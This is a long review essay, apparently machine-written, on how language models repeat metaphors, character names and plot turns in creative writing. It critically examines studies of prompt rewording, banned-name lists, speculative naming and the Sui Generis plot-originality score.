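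The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to Heraclitus. A model that has learned from human writing could favour it because people do. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowd workers, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. We therefore don't know whether 20% or 80% of human answers would use the river, and this matters more to the argument than any of the clustering results.

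Two later papers compare models with people on other tasks. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) took 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers, and collected 50 replies from each of 23 open models. It used the same embedding model as the original study. Average similarity was 0.66 between answers from two different people, 0.75 between answers from two different models, and 0.86 between two answers from the same model. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, where the gap is 0.09, about half the gap of 0.20 between different people and a single model.

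The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and measured the one-model gap again, with another embedding model and with a count of shared character sequences. The gap hardly changed. Style is harder to rule out than length, because volunteers write in many different ways and chat models tend to share a register, so some of the gap may have little to do with ideas. Nonsense can also score as diverse on this measure, which is why the smallest models looked unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque, where their output had broken down.

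In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. When asked to pick any word, the models answered *serendipity* 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories, based on published data on how people name members of a category. The models also tended to skip the answers that people give second, such as *orange* and *tomato*.

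Parikh's result is strong evidence that different models converge, and it doesn't depend on any threshold. But naming a tree tests what comes to mind first, while writing a metaphor leaves some room for invention. People might repeat themselves less when asked for a metaphor, and so might models. Studies that compare models and people on product ideas are closer to creative work, but none of these results show how often people would choose the river as a metaphor for time.

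### Whether the remedy has to be training

The main evidence for changing how developers train models was the failure of min-p sampling. Min-p discards every token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. This is meant to let users raise the temperature without getting gibberish. Jiang and colleagues found that it slightly reduced extreme repetition but left most of the similarity in place.

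Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods and no evidence about prompts. They also doubt that min-p, the method the hivemind study tested, increases diversity at all. In an earlier paper, Schaeffer and two co-authors re-examined the human ratings collected by min-p's designers. They reported that the original analysis left out a third of the scores, and that the full data showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

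The test still has some value. Jiang and colleagues ran min-p at a temperature of 2, double their usual setting, and showed that a much higher temperature wasn't enough, even with a safeguard against nonsense. That fits the older evidence that temperature mostly changes wording. The broader conclusion doesn't follow, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* already cites the min-p result as a reason for not varying the sampling settings at all.

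Jiang and colleagues reported one piece of evidence that points towards training as a cause. Developers use reward models, which score replies, to steer a model during post-training. These scores agreed less well with human ratings when people considered the replies about equally good. Training with a reward model that scores one of several equally good answers higher could make a chat model stop giving the others. However, any scorer's correlation with human ratings will tend to fall when the ratings hardly differ, because most of the remaining variation is noise. The result is therefore compatible with the training explanation but gives it little support. Jiang and colleagues leave the question of causes to future work.

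Other work provides evidence that training can help, though not that it is necessary. Klypa and Cherednichenko's modified fine-tuning, for example, produced more distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*. A more modest version of the original conclusion, that users shouldn't have to fix the problem themselves, is reasonable. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a company can also add an instruction to every conversation without involving the user.

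Jiang and colleagues shared their data for the reanalysis but don't appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their discussion of limitations that the contrast between river and weaver "may oversimplify" creative expression, and that embeddings may miss some of the variation. They are more cautious in a revised version of the paper, where they describe the clusters as prominent regions of the two-dimensional map, say that random pairs aren't a matched baseline, and present training as one important part of the answer. It is unclear whether the reanalysis prompted these changes.

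### Six ways to ask for a metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues compared six phrasings on their twelve topics to find out whether a prompt could do what min-p hadn't. The plain version was "Write a metaphor about" followed by the topic, such as time, love or food. Another asked for a "creative" metaphor, and a third for an original and memorable one without clichés. A fourth suggested drawing on an unexpected domain and promised bonus points for originality. A fifth gave the model a poet persona, beginning "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." The sixth told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. Each of the 15 models answered every version 50 times per topic, for a total of 54,000 replies.

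The main measure was effective rank, which estimates how many directions in the embedding space the replies spread across. A program finds the principal directions of variation and the variance λᵢ along each of them, and converts these variances into shares:

qᵢ = λᵢ ÷ (sum of all λ)

Effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The effective rank uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas, with directions in place of ideas. It would be 1 if all the variation lay along one direction, and 50 if the variation were spread evenly over 50 directions.

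All five rewordings raised the effective rank of the replies. The poet persona raised it most, from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled replies and from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model's. Longer replies can't explain the increase, because the poet persona's replies were about a quarter shorter than the plain prompt's. The average distance between replies changed less, with the mean similarity between two replies in the pool falling from about 0.66 to 0.56.

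The poet persona made each model's replies more varied, but it rarely moved the models further from one another. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's replies and measured how far apart the 15 averages pointed. Under the persona, the averages were further apart for only one of the twelve topics. The models had apparently all shifted in much the same direction, so the prompt reduced the repetition within each model more than the resemblance between companies' models.

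To see whether the new text contained new ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 sort replies by core idea. For each topic, it sorted 100 replies each from the plain prompt and two of the rewordings. The researchers then repeated this with a fresh sample.

| Average over twelve topics | Plain prompt | Poet persona | "Avoid what most models write" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
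| Commonest idea, share of classifiable replies | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Commonest idea, share of all replies | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Replies that fitted no listed idea | 0.20 | 0.39–0.45 | 0.39–0.45 |

The effective rank nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, which wasn't statistically significant. One explanation is that effective rank mostly reflects wording. A startling poet still describes time as a river, but in stranger language, and each strange phrase adds a little variation in a new direction.

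The plain replies are good evidence for this explanation. By average distance, time was the least varied of the twelve topics within each model, but by effective rank it was the second most varied. The replies cluster tightly around the river metaphor, but the small differences between them point in many directions, and effective rank doesn't measure how small they are. Because it rates these replies as unusually diverse, effective rank can't be trusted to detect new metaphors.

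The two rewordings in the table have almost identical counts of ideas, although the poet persona increased the average distance in the pool by 30% and the instruction to avoid what most models write increased it by only 10%, the least of the five. If the distances had reflected ideas, the poet persona should have had a much higher count.

But the test of ideas also had serious weaknesses and may have missed a real gain. It counted only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the 100 replies, so it left out rarer metaphors, however good they were. If the prompt mainly replaced a few common metaphors with many rare ones, the effective number of ideas would barely change. Replies with the new metaphors would instead join the group that fitted no listed idea, and that group roughly doubled.

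By a rough calculation, if each of those replies contained its own idea, the effective number over all 100 replies would rise from about 8 under the plain prompt to about 20 under the poet persona. If they merely blended the common metaphors, or described them too oddly for the labeller to recognize, the increase from 3.3 to 4.0 would be close to the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues say their method can't tell these cases apart.

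The significance test was also insensitive, because it counted the topics in which the number of ideas went up and ignored the size of the change. With twelve topics, a result is significant only if at least ten move in the same direction. The lowest p-value for any of the idea counts was 0.39, which corresponds to eight topics moving one way and four the other. That is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

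The decline of the most common idea is harder to dismiss. Under the poet persona, its share of all replies fell in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Part of that drop comes from the growth in unclassified replies, but the share also fell among replies the labeller could classify, from about a half to a third. If the models had only paraphrased the same ideas, that share would not have changed. So the rewordings probably made models choose their most common metaphor less often, but it is unclear whether they switched to new metaphors or to their other usual ones.

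Existing data could answer much of this question. The detailed labels used to count rivers and thieves cover only the plain prompt. Applying them to the 750 replies about time under the poet persona, with no minimum of ten, would show how many rivers remained and what replaced the rest. Human ratings of the results, which nobody has collected, would also help because some of the unclassified replies may be metaphors that no reader could follow.

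## Character names: what happens when the favourite names are banned

Repeated names are easier to count than repeated metaphors because they can be identified without an embedding model, however unusual the surrounding prose. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Elara* appeared about 85,500 times as often in 2,000 pieces of fiction by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as in human text. The ratio is so high mainly because people almost never use the name, so its share of characters is more informative. In a larger experiment by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, 18% of the named characters in English stories were called Elara. *Elias* appears in more than a quarter of the 20,000 stories studied in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026).

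Favourites differ between companies and change from one model version to the next. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to invent a single expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the expert Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66% of its replies, but the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 6%. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the developer actively suppressed the name, but their only evidence is the decline, which a change in training data could also have caused. They also used only 30 prompts per model and published figures for just a handful of names, so we can't tell whether Sonnet 4.6 had become more varied or had switched to another favourite.

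They also argue that favourite names appear together far more often than chance would predict, but their main example is weak evidence for this. In replies about two experts, Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez 60% of the time and Marcus Chen 30%, so by chance both would appear in 18% of replies, and they actually appeared together in 23%. Claude Opus 4 is a better example, with 20% against an expected 10%.

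### Telling old favourites from new ones

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested whether changes to the prompt, or to the steps around it, could reduce the repetition. Between May and July 2026 they generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and eight methods, about 200 for each combination. The 20 models are variants of ten, since the researchers counted a model separately when it read pictures, reasoned before answering or had extra training. Each story had to include five given elements in a fixed order. Two-fifths of the stories were in English and the rest in Spanish, French and German.

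The researchers measured repetition by the collision probability of the characters' names. They left out characters without a proper name, such as "the detective", and those named after an element in the prompt.

They then split the measure into known and emergent repetition. A name is *known* if at least 2% of a model's characters had it when the model wrote without special instructions. Repetition of any other name is *emergent*. Suppose 30 of 100 characters are named Elara and each of the rest has a unique name. The collision probability is (30 × 29) ÷ (100 × 99), or 0.088, and all of it is known. If a ban on Elara leads the model to name those 30 characters Hemlock instead, the probability is still 0.088 but all of it is emergent, so a researcher who searched only for Elara would wrongly conclude that the ban had eliminated the repetition.

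Paech and colleagues' main result has this weakness. They fine-tuned models to avoid overused words and phrases, and reported a drop of about 90% in the patterns on their own list. (They also checked the overall variety of vocabulary, which stayed at 95–102% of its original level.)

The table shows the average results for the eight methods. The middle column leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters.

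| Method | Change in collision probability | Share of commonest name | English names found in US birth records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | (starts at 0.070) | 20.9% | 52.2% |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | +0.011 | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| Ban on the 20 favourites | −0.051 | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Placeholders, then one set of names | −0.043 | 10.2% | 39.1% |
| Reviewer with a name count | −0.060 | 5.0% | 37.7% |
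| Placeholders, then five sets of names | −0.062 | 4.6% | 42.7% |
| Five sets, moderate penalty for common names | −0.065 | 3.4% | 44.0% |
| Five sets, strict limit on common names | −0.067 | 2.6% | 43.7% |

### A vague request and a list of names

Asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition overall. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, but the average change was +0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to +0.026), so the instruction may have had no effect.

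Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that telling a model to avoid something may make the model more likely to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) offers some support. In just over a quarter of the cases where models used a word they had been told to avoid, naming the word had raised its probability. But *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found no consistent rebound of this kind. A forbidden concept remained detectable in the models' internal states, but less so than one the prompt had simply mentioned.

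The explanation also fits the naming results badly. The ban mentions 20 names and works much better than the vague request, which mentions none. A likelier reason, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues didn't test, is that the models don't treat their favourites as clichés. *Elara* is rare in human writing, so a model that learned from people which names are clichéd would be unlikely to count it as one.

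For the ban, each model received a list of its own 20 most common names and an instruction not to use them. Leaving out Llama, the known part of the collision probability fell from 0.0703 to 0.0021. But the emergent part rose from about 0.002 to 0.0142, the highest of any method. Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber, and after the ban it named 44 Hemlock. A version of Gemma fine-tuned with Paech and colleagues' method named 51 characters Fitzwilliam. Qwen 3.6 moved from Elara to Zog, and Ministral 3 from Elias to Veyra. (Hemlock and Fitzwilliam were new only in the sense that Gemma had rarely used them before. Both were already on the researchers' general list of overused names, and an "Old man Hemlock" also kept turning up in the persona jokes that Paglieri and colleagues collected.)

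Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, since squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. In their own figures, the total of the two parts fell by 78% after the ban, from about 0.073 to 0.016, so two random characters shared a name about one time in 61 instead of one in 14. The known part fell by 0.068 and the emergent part rose by 0.012, which means that less than a fifth of the lost repetition came back under new names. Their conclusion that banlists "do not remove slop" (*slop* is their word for overused material) is therefore too strong.

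The total fell in 19 of the 20 models. Ministral's new favourite was more common than its old one (42 Veyras against 30 Eliases), but its total still fell because its other names were more evenly spread. The ban also roughly doubled the average number of different names per model, from 75 to 154.

Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, as its collision probability rose from 0.028 to 0.081, though the first figure rests on only about 30 characters. Before the ban, it used proper names in only 12% of its stories. The ban apparently led it to treat naming as part of the task, and it then named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

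The name Barnaby became more common in the stories by Qwen 3.5 9B after the ban, rising from ten appearances to 25 and from third most common name to first. Its earlier rank should have put it on the model's list of banned names, so either the list omitted it or the model did not follow the instruction.

The researchers say that fine-tuning, too, replaces old favourites with new ones, but their name counts for Gemma show a smaller change. Without a ban in the prompt, the fine-tuned version had about half the collision probability of the original (0.044 against 0.091). Its favourite was still Tiber, which appeared 47 times instead of 68, and Flora was the only new name among its top three. Fitzwilliam became the favourite only when the researchers added the ban.

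### Real names and invented ones

The ban's clearer drawback is that it made the names less natural. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured this by looking the names up in official records for each language. The share of characters with a recorded first name fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in English, from 65.0% to 26.8% in Spanish, and from 42.7% to 8.7% in German. When their favourite names were banned, the models often made names up and seldom chose other real ones.

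How much this matters depends on the story, since Zog suits an alien better than an accountant. A recorded name can also be wrong for its character. The researchers acknowledge that the records can't measure whether a name fits, and their reader test didn't include any stories written under the ban.

The same records allow a rough comparison with the names people give their children. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most popular registered names. In French, *Leo* was first on both lists, but the models gave it to 16.6% of characters, while parents gave it to only 0.7% of babies. The models were therefore not just copying the popularity of real names.

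But real names can be concentrated too. María accounts for 12.3% of the Spanish register and José for 5.5%. By my calculation, which sums the squared shares, the top five names alone give two people drawn from the register about a 2% chance of sharing a name. That is higher than the models' average of 1.6% after the ban. Births and whole populations are both imperfect comparisons, because novelists choose names for effect and avoid confusing their readers. Stories by people given the same five elements would be a better comparison, but the experiment has none, so nobody knows how much repetition of names would be normal.

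### Choosing names after writing the story

The methods in the last three rows of the table are versions of what Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes the story with a placeholder for each character's name.
2. In a second request, the model proposes five sets of names that would suit the story and gives each set a probability. This is a form of verbalized sampling.
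3. A program scores each name by how common it is. The score is the name's share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or its share in the current run so far, whichever is higher.
4. The program picks one of the five sets, favouring probable sets with uncommon names.
5. It puts the names into the story and adds them to its running count.

In the version with a moderate penalty, the chance of picking a set is proportional to

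p × exp(−10s)

where p is the probability that the model gave the set and s is the sum of its names' scores. Suppose one set has a probability of 0.5 but includes Elara, which has a score of 0.3, and another has a probability of 0.1 and only unused names. Their weights are 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and 0.1, so the program is four times as likely to pick the second set. The strict version instead takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest total score.

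Most of the improvement comes from the first two steps. When the program ignored the scores and picked a set at random according to the stated probabilities, the collision probability still fell by 89%, from 0.073 to 0.008. Using the scores with the strict limit halved the remaining probability to 0.004, for a total reduction of 95%.

Placeholders alone did much less. When each model filled them with a single set of names, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Asking for several sets therefore matters, but it is unclear whether the stated probabilities also matter, because the researchers didn't test choosing one of the five sets at random with equal probability.

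The effect of the running count is also hard to separate from that of the names' shares in ordinary stories, since the scores combine the two. The best clue is the difference between early and later stories in each run, because the program ignores the count until it has recorded more than 50 names. In the strict version, the collision probability was 0.012 in the early stories and 0.003 in later ones.

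### Why 95% is too flattering

Mozo Quesada and colleagues count full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names. This has little effect on ordinary stories, where only 3–5% of names have more than one part, but more under speculative naming, where 39–43% do. The three most common names in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stories under the strict limit were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, and a reader would probably notice the repeated first name. Voss and Thorne are also familiar from Elara Voss, which Brzozowski and Chung found to be a favourite name of OpenAI's models, and Gemini's Aris Thorne.

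When the researchers counted only first names, the strict version's collision probability rose from 0.004 to 0.0100. That would still be a reduction of about 86%, assuming the starting figure barely changes. But it is almost level with the 0.0108 of the reviewer method, in which a program checks each story's names against a running database and asks the model to replace any that it has used too often. (The paper is inconsistent about why the Kaelens got through. One passage says that the program scores first names, and another says that it scores whole names.)

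The choice between them may then depend on token use. Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. The reviewer averages 2.8 times as many, but a single story can take from 470 to 16,885 tokens, depending on the number of revisions. The ban uses about a third more tokens than an ordinary request and gives the largest reduction per token. It may be the sensible choice for someone who wants a few stories and doesn't mind invented names.

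### Reasoning, pictures and readers

Letting a model reason before it answers didn't make its names more varied. Four models came in versions with and without reasoning, and all four had a slightly higher collision probability with reasoning. Two of the differences were 0.001, and the largest was 0.026. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are better evidence that reasoning doesn't help than that it does harm.

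Showing the five story elements as pictures instead of a written list sometimes greatly reduced the collision probability. It fell from 0.135 to 0.014 for Qwen 3.5 9B, from 0.151 to 0.065 for Qwen 3.6, and from 0.177 to 0.102 for the reasoning version of Qwen 3.6. Ministral improved slightly, and Gemma did not improve. The researchers suggest that pictures tie a story to concrete details and so lead to more varied names. But the effect was large only in the Qwen family, so the cause could equally be something specific to how Qwen handles images.

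Three people, the study's first author and two students from outside the project, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names more natural under the strict version than in ordinary stories in 6 of 8 pairs, with four more pairs tied, and more natural than under the reviewer method in 4 of 8. They found the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10 pairs. None of these results is statistically significant, but so few pairs could easily miss a real difference. The only significant result was that readers preferred reading the reviewer method's stories to ordinary ones (8 of 9 pairs, p = 0.039), and this could well be luck because they answered three questions about each of three comparisons.

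### The missing names were available

The models can clearly produce a wider range of character names than they usually do. When the prompt asked for several sets, the same models that kept writing about Elara supplied many other names, and the share of real names stayed fairly close to its usual level. Their preference for invented names under the ban therefore doesn't mean that they had run out of real ones.

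An older experiment, in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), supports this. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked three chat models for a random English first name, 1,000 times each. An early Gemma model answered *Anya* about 40% of the time. The reported entropies correspond to an effective number of 24 to 56 names, compared with about 620 for a sample of American babies. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 200 names, training less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model contained, and the effective number rose to between 296 and 340. Most of the replies were names that weren't among the 200, so the models must have known them already. Names also became more varied when the fine-tuning covered only other random choices, such as fruits and countries.

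The evidence that post-training causes the suppression is weaker. *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* (2024), an informal test by a pseudonymous author, gave base and chat models the opening of a fantasy novel that broke off just before the hero's name. Most of the base models gave their most likely continuation a probability of 4% or less, though one, Qwen 2.5, gave it 28%. The chat models' probabilities were much more concentrated. The test used a single story opening and looked only at the first token of the name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues didn't compare base and chat versions, so their results can't show whether post-training is the cause.

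Even a model with thousands of names available has no record of which ones it has used in separate conversations. Without the scores, Elara was the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9–12% of the characters. With the scores, Elara's share fell sharply early in the run, and Kaelen became the most common name at 4–6%. In all 19 models, the most common name in the run without scores ended up with a smaller share under the strict limit.

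A count kept outside the model is therefore most useful to someone who generates many stories, such as a publisher or a company building a training set. Someone who wants one story has no earlier names to count, but can still benefit from asking for several sets of names. The right limit depends on the purpose. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that the strict version repeats names less than human fiction does, and recommend the moderate penalty to anyone who wants a more natural level of repetition.

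None of this produces new plots. In speculative naming, the program chooses the names after the model has finished the story, so they can't affect the plot. Mozo Quesada and colleagues don't claim to have diversified plots, and their other measurements suggest that the stories stay alike. When they left out the five prescribed elements, the average embedding similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312 and the share of near-duplicates from 38% to 71%, whichever naming method they used.

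## Stories: recurring lighthouse keepers and repeated plot turns

Two stories can have the same plot but different character names, or share a name and be otherwise unrelated, so researchers have to check separately whether settings and plots repeat. The simplest way to start is to count words. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from chat models in the spring of 2026, and just over half of them mentioned a lighthouse.

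### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno used four fairly small models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and a reasoning version of OLMo, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. Each model answered five requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", a thousand times each. Another model then listed the names, places and professions in every story, and a statistical procedure picked out the few words that covered most of the stories.

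At least one of the eleven selected words appears in 88.3% of the stories. *Lighthouse* appears in 51.2% and *keeper* in 48.1%. The next most common are the names Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). The other six are professions, such as clockmaker, librarian and mayor, each appearing in no more than 7% of stories.

A story counts towards the 88.3% if it contains any of the eleven words, such as "mayor", even once. The figure is still far higher than for stories written by people. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the words in 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. Those stories are about as long as the models' (roughly 650 words), and the counts imply that at most 1.4% contain any of the eleven words. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Reddit writers were answering thousands of different prompts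 and the models were answering one.

The models use individual words at quite different rates, contrary to the abstract's claim that they differ little. The name Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's, while Claude hardly uses any of the three. All four models mention lighthouses, but Claude does so nearly seven times as often per word as GPT. Claude also gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

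None of the five requests asked for variety, and every story came from a separate conversation, as with the thousand jokes. The result therefore shows what models write by default, but not what they would write if asked for something unusual. Hamilton and Mimno mention in a footnote that more complex prompts gave similar results, but they publish no figures.

Stories can share words without sharing plots. In the reprinted Gemini story, Elias tends a lighthouse that signals to the stars, but a lighthouse in another story could be the scene of a murder. Claude's repeated title suggests that its plots overlap too, but nobody coded the plots.

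### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

Published fiction doesn't explain how often the eleven words appear. In a collection of 2,700 contemporary books, *Elias* appears 2.7 times per million words, about 900 times less often than in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno then searched the web text the Allen Institute used to train OLMo 3, and finally the model's post-training data, where a classifier identified 78,958 stories. The table gives occurrences per million words. Its last column covers only OLMo's stories because Hamilton and Mimno searched only OLMo's data.

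| Word | Contemporary novels | Fiction in OLMo's web text | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data | Stories by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |

Post-training data looks like a plausible source for the names. All three are much more common there than in novels or web fiction, and they appear in the same order of frequency as in OLMo's own stories. The lighthouse fits this explanation less well. It is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, yet OLMo uses it almost 200 times as often as those stories do. *Keeper* is rarer in the post-training stories than in web fiction.

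Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053, or 3.8%, contain at least one of the eleven words. (The counts for the separate training stages add up to 3,010, which fits the percentage slightly better.) Hamilton and Mimno call these "lighthouse" stories, but the label also covers stories about librarians. Up to 1.4% of ordinary Reddit stories also contain one of these words, so a fair number of the 3,053 may have nothing to do with Elias or his lighthouse.

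The share rises from 3.0% in the supervised examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno therefore emphasize the later stages, where the algorithms may also have a stronger effect. Much of the other post-training fiction contains copyrighted characters or adult content, and they speculate that alignment training steers models towards the safest stories available, which are the ones about lighthouses.

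This would explain how a few thousand stories could have such a large effect, but it remains a guess. Nobody has retrained OLMo without those stories to see whether Elara and the lighthouse go away. The stories could also be a result of the same habit in earlier models. About three-quarters of the post-training fiction derives from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs, so chat models probably wrote most of it. OLMo may have picked up Elara from one of those models, and we would still need to explain where that model got her.

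Later papers describe the search as more conclusive than it was. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call it an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Narrative Flattening* that the search traces the recurring names, settings and professions to preference data, but more than two-thirds of the matching stories are in the supervised examples.

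### Counting plot turns

In Kafka's short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the text up to the policeman's reply and collected 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 he says to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

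Xu and colleagues wanted to count such repeated pieces of plot, which they call echoes, however much the wording varied. Their method takes a finished story, by a person or a model, and works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the story into segments of 50 words, or 30 words for plot summaries.
2. After each segment, a model reads the story so far and writes 20 alternative continuations.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each continuation contains a piece of plot similar to a later segment of the original, ignoring names, particular objects and dates. The share that do is the echo rate, pᵢⱼ, for segment i and a cut after segment j.
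4. The program combines a segment's echo rates into its Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind").

The score is a weighted average of negative logarithms over all the cuts before the segment:

SGᵢ = −(sum of 0.9ʲ × ln pᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of 0.9ʲ), for j = 1 to i − 1

A rare plot turn gets a high score. Early cuts count more, because a model that produces the same turn when given only the opening is repeating itself more than one given most of the story.

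In one premise, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota wrapped around a lamp post. Suppose the third segment reveals an unconscious driver, and a driver also appears in 5 of the 20 continuations from the first cut and 10 of the 20 from the second. The echo rates are 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is (0.9 × 1.386 + 0.81 × 0.693) ÷ 1.71, or about 1.06.

The checks on the method are encouraging but small. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity. The judges agreed with each other only fairly well (a kappa of 0.33). When LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human stories, their scores fell by 4% on average, so the measure depends little on wording. Four readers rated how surprising they found 159 segments of LLaMA-3's stories. The method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with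 their average rating, slightly higher than any one reader's correlation with the other three.

### How large the gap is between people and models

Xu and colleagues scored stories based on 50 Reddit prompts and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. For each, they compared the human text with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-70B wrote from the same prompt or from the summary's first two sentences. Human stories scored higher in every comparison, and the gap between human and LLaMA-3 stories was more than 6 points.

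It is hard to say what 6 points means because the scale has a jump in it. A plot turn that appears in one of the 20 continuations at every cut scores 3.00. If it never appears, the program must replace zero with a small number, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The top score in the printed example is 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so the replacement was apparently one in a million. Going from one appearance in 20 to none therefore adds nearly 11 points, more than the gap between people and LLaMA-3.

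The size of the gap depends on the number substituted for zero. Statisticians often count a zero as half an occurrence, which would cap each segment's score at 3.7. People would presumably still score higher, but a 6-point gap would be impossible. The safest reading is that human stories contain many more plot turns that the model didn't produce in any of its 20 attempts.

A more serious problem is that a model wrote all the alternative continuations, even for the human stories, so a human story scores high if it is unlike what the model would write. If a hundred people had all ended the Toyota story with the same time traveller, each story could still score 13.82, provided that none of the model's continuations included him. The score shows that models repeat themselves and that people differ from models, but it doesn't quite show that people differ from one another.

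Xu and colleagues checked whether models repeat only themselves. They scored 40 stories by LLaMA-3 against continuations by GPT-4, and the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. The two models therefore share many plot turns. However, the sampling settings may exaggerate the repetition, because the models wrote the stories without a limit on token choice but wrote the continuations using only the most likely tokens, which together made up half of the probability.

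Changing the instructions hardly affected the scores, which had a standard deviation of only 1.1 across 20 different story instructions written by GPT-4. As with the ten ways of requesting a joke, this is evidence about rewording a request, and we don't know whether any of the 20 instructions asked for an unusual plot. However, premises that led people to write high-scoring stories tended to do the same for GPT-4 (a rank correlation of 0.48) and LLaMA-3 (0.34), so a better premise can apparently lead to less predictable plots.

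Choosing among many attempts can also raise a story's originality score. In one trial, GPT-4 wrote a story piece by piece, with 100 candidates for each piece, and a program kept the highest-scoring candidate. The result scored 5.3 points above an ordinary GPT-4 story and reached the human level, but took about 2,000 times as many model calls. When Xu and colleagues rescored it using 100 continuations per cut instead of 20, it got 3.8, while the human story got about 10.2. Much of its apparent originality came from plot turns that recur too rarely to show up in 20 continuations. This single story suggests that GPT-4 can write less common plot turns but rarely does.

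Microsoft's web page about the score, *Sui Generis*, makes the stronger claim that human creativity brings something to a story "that LLMs can't recreate". The experiment can't support this, because 20 continuations are too few to distinguish a plot turn that a model rarely produces from one it can't produce.

### Where "7 to 9 times" comes from

The best-known number from *Echoes in AI* may be one that it doesn't contain. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite it for the statement that the gap in plot diversity between models and people is "7 to 9 times". The figures 7 and 9 do appear there, but they describe a different quantity, the drop ratio, which Xu and colleagues use to study pacing:

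dropᵢ = (SGᵢ − SGᵢ₊₁) ÷ SGᵢ − 0.5, or zero if this is negative

The drop is the amount by which a fall in score from one segment to the next exceeds 50%. A fall from 10 to 3 is 70%, so the drop is 20 percentage points. A fall of half or less counts as zero. A high average drop means that surprising turns often lead straight into predictable ones. Xu and colleagues found that this usually happened when a model rushed to resolve the plot and left its mysteries unexplained.

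| Stories | People | Model | Difference in percentage points | Model ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit prompts, GPT-4 | 3.7% | 11.3% | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Reddit prompts, LLaMA-3 | 1.7% | 9.0% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Television plots, GPT-4 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 8.7 | 23 |
| Television plots, LLaMA-3 | 0.5% | 7.8% | 7.3 | 16 |

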